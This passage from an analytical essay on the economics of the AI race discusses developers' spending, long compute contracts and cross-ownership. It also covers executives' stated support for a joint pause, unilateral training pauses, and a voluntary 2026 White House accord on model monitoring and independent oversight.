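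Sano and Ireland doubted that developers could keep losing money long enough for others to copy them. Losses of $567 million a quarter would not force Anthropic out, because its cash would last for decades. Its long contracts are the greater danger. If the $900.9 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $90 billion a year, more than its revenue at the October rate.

Such contracts can also be a strategy to make rivals invest less, since a payment that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the chips is a believable commitment. A simpler explanation is that cloud companies want long contracts before they build. It also isn't clear that rivals have invested less. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. In the Nash model, profitable early developers would attract such an entrant, but overconfidence or a fear of falling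 behind would have the same effect. SpaceX also earns rent from Anthropic, so it can profit from part of its investment even if it wins nothing in the race.

Investors in the largest companies seem less patient. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of its market value in a day after reporting its results, while Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, lost almost nothing. If shareholders keep reacting this way, managers will find it hard to spend more than is profitable, whatever their rivals do. The evidence is weak, because Alphabet's advertising business also slowed and this was the reaction to a single quarter's results. Meanwhile, buyers were seeking nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, a few weeks after the company reported an operating loss.

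Some developers also own parts of their rivals, which none of the models so far allows for. Alphabet owns nearly 10 percent of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Suppose two profit-maximisers compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, and the first owns a tenth of the second. If the second wins, the first still gets 10, so winning is worth only 90 more to it than losing. It invests 22.4 and its rival 24.9, so the total falls from 50 to 47.4. This effect is small, but part-ownership also weakens spite, since the owner bears a tenth of any loss it inflicts on the other company.

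### Whether they would slow down if their rivals did

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer this too, but that an "enforceable agreement" would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men to motivate their model, in which a firm facing a severe enough danger wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

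The two answers also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by continuing after the other stops. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to see each other stop and trust each other to respond, but they don't need anyone to punish a firm that continues. Amodei asks for enforcement, which suggests he expects some rivals to break their word. He may think they see less danger than he does or care more about leading.

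A developer that cared only about its lead would have no reason to want a joint pause, since neither a pause nor a shared catastrophe would change which company is ahead. If Hassabis and Amodei sincerely favour a joint pause, they aren't maximising relative payoff. Selection could still drive their companies to race, since it acts on what companies do and how they fare, regardless of what their leaders want. Hassabis and Amodei could also say they favour a pause without giving anything up. The head of a leading company might favour one because it would preserve the lead, or claim to favour one to win the trust of customers and regulators.

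Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus, where misleading investors could get it into legal trouble. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not others do, but will slow down only under an industry-wide arrangement. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. This is what Gan's model predicts for a profit-maximising lab. Evaluators hardly slow a lab down, and they could help rivals check whether it was keeping an agreement. But a prospectus has to list anything that could hurt the business, so a warning about faster rivals is also ordinary legal caution.

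OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 without waiting for a joint agreement. The pauses are hard to reconcile with the strictest prediction of selection under shared risk, that a lab slowing down alone can only lose ground. They fit private risk better, because a company whose own system causes harm may face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke new rules, and so has a selfish reason to stop and repair its safeguards. The pauses also fit the case in Fudenberg and Koh's later model where the danger is so high that the leading firm slows down for a while even against a rival that never does. However, a company loses little ground in a short pause, and it may have other work for its researchers and chips in the meantime.

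It would be more revealing if a rival slowed down in response, without having had an accident of its own. The spending plans show no sign of this. In July, the four large companies planned to spend a combined $720 to $745 billion in 2026. In October, the range was $720 to $740 billion, after Meta raised the low end of its range and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries. But a company can stop a training run without cancelling a data centre, so rivals could have slowed their research without changing these plans.

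### An accord that leaves speed alone

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, with no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. It also has no penalties or limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

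One would expect these terms from companies that want to be safer without giving up any chance of winning. If every signatory bears a similar cost, none falls behind another, so even a developer that cares only about relative payoff could accept them. The terms also fit Tsoy's model, in which firms invest in safety because failures cost them money. The signatories wrote of building trust with customers and the public, and an auditor's approval could help them sell AI to a bank or a hospital.

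They may equally have signed to avoid stricter laws, or because it is hard to refuse an invitation from the president. Rivals that agreed to slow down together might also have to answer to competition authorities, which could explain why the accord doesn't mention speed even if all of them wanted a limit. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord includes a statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Companies that feared being undercut by less careful competitors would want such a law, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest, but the statement doesn't commit anyone to supporting one.

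The list of signatories also limits what the accord can show about the race. Nvidia sells chips to the developers, so it earns more when they all invest more. Amazon and Microsoft, which together account for more than half of the capital spending in the table, did not sign.
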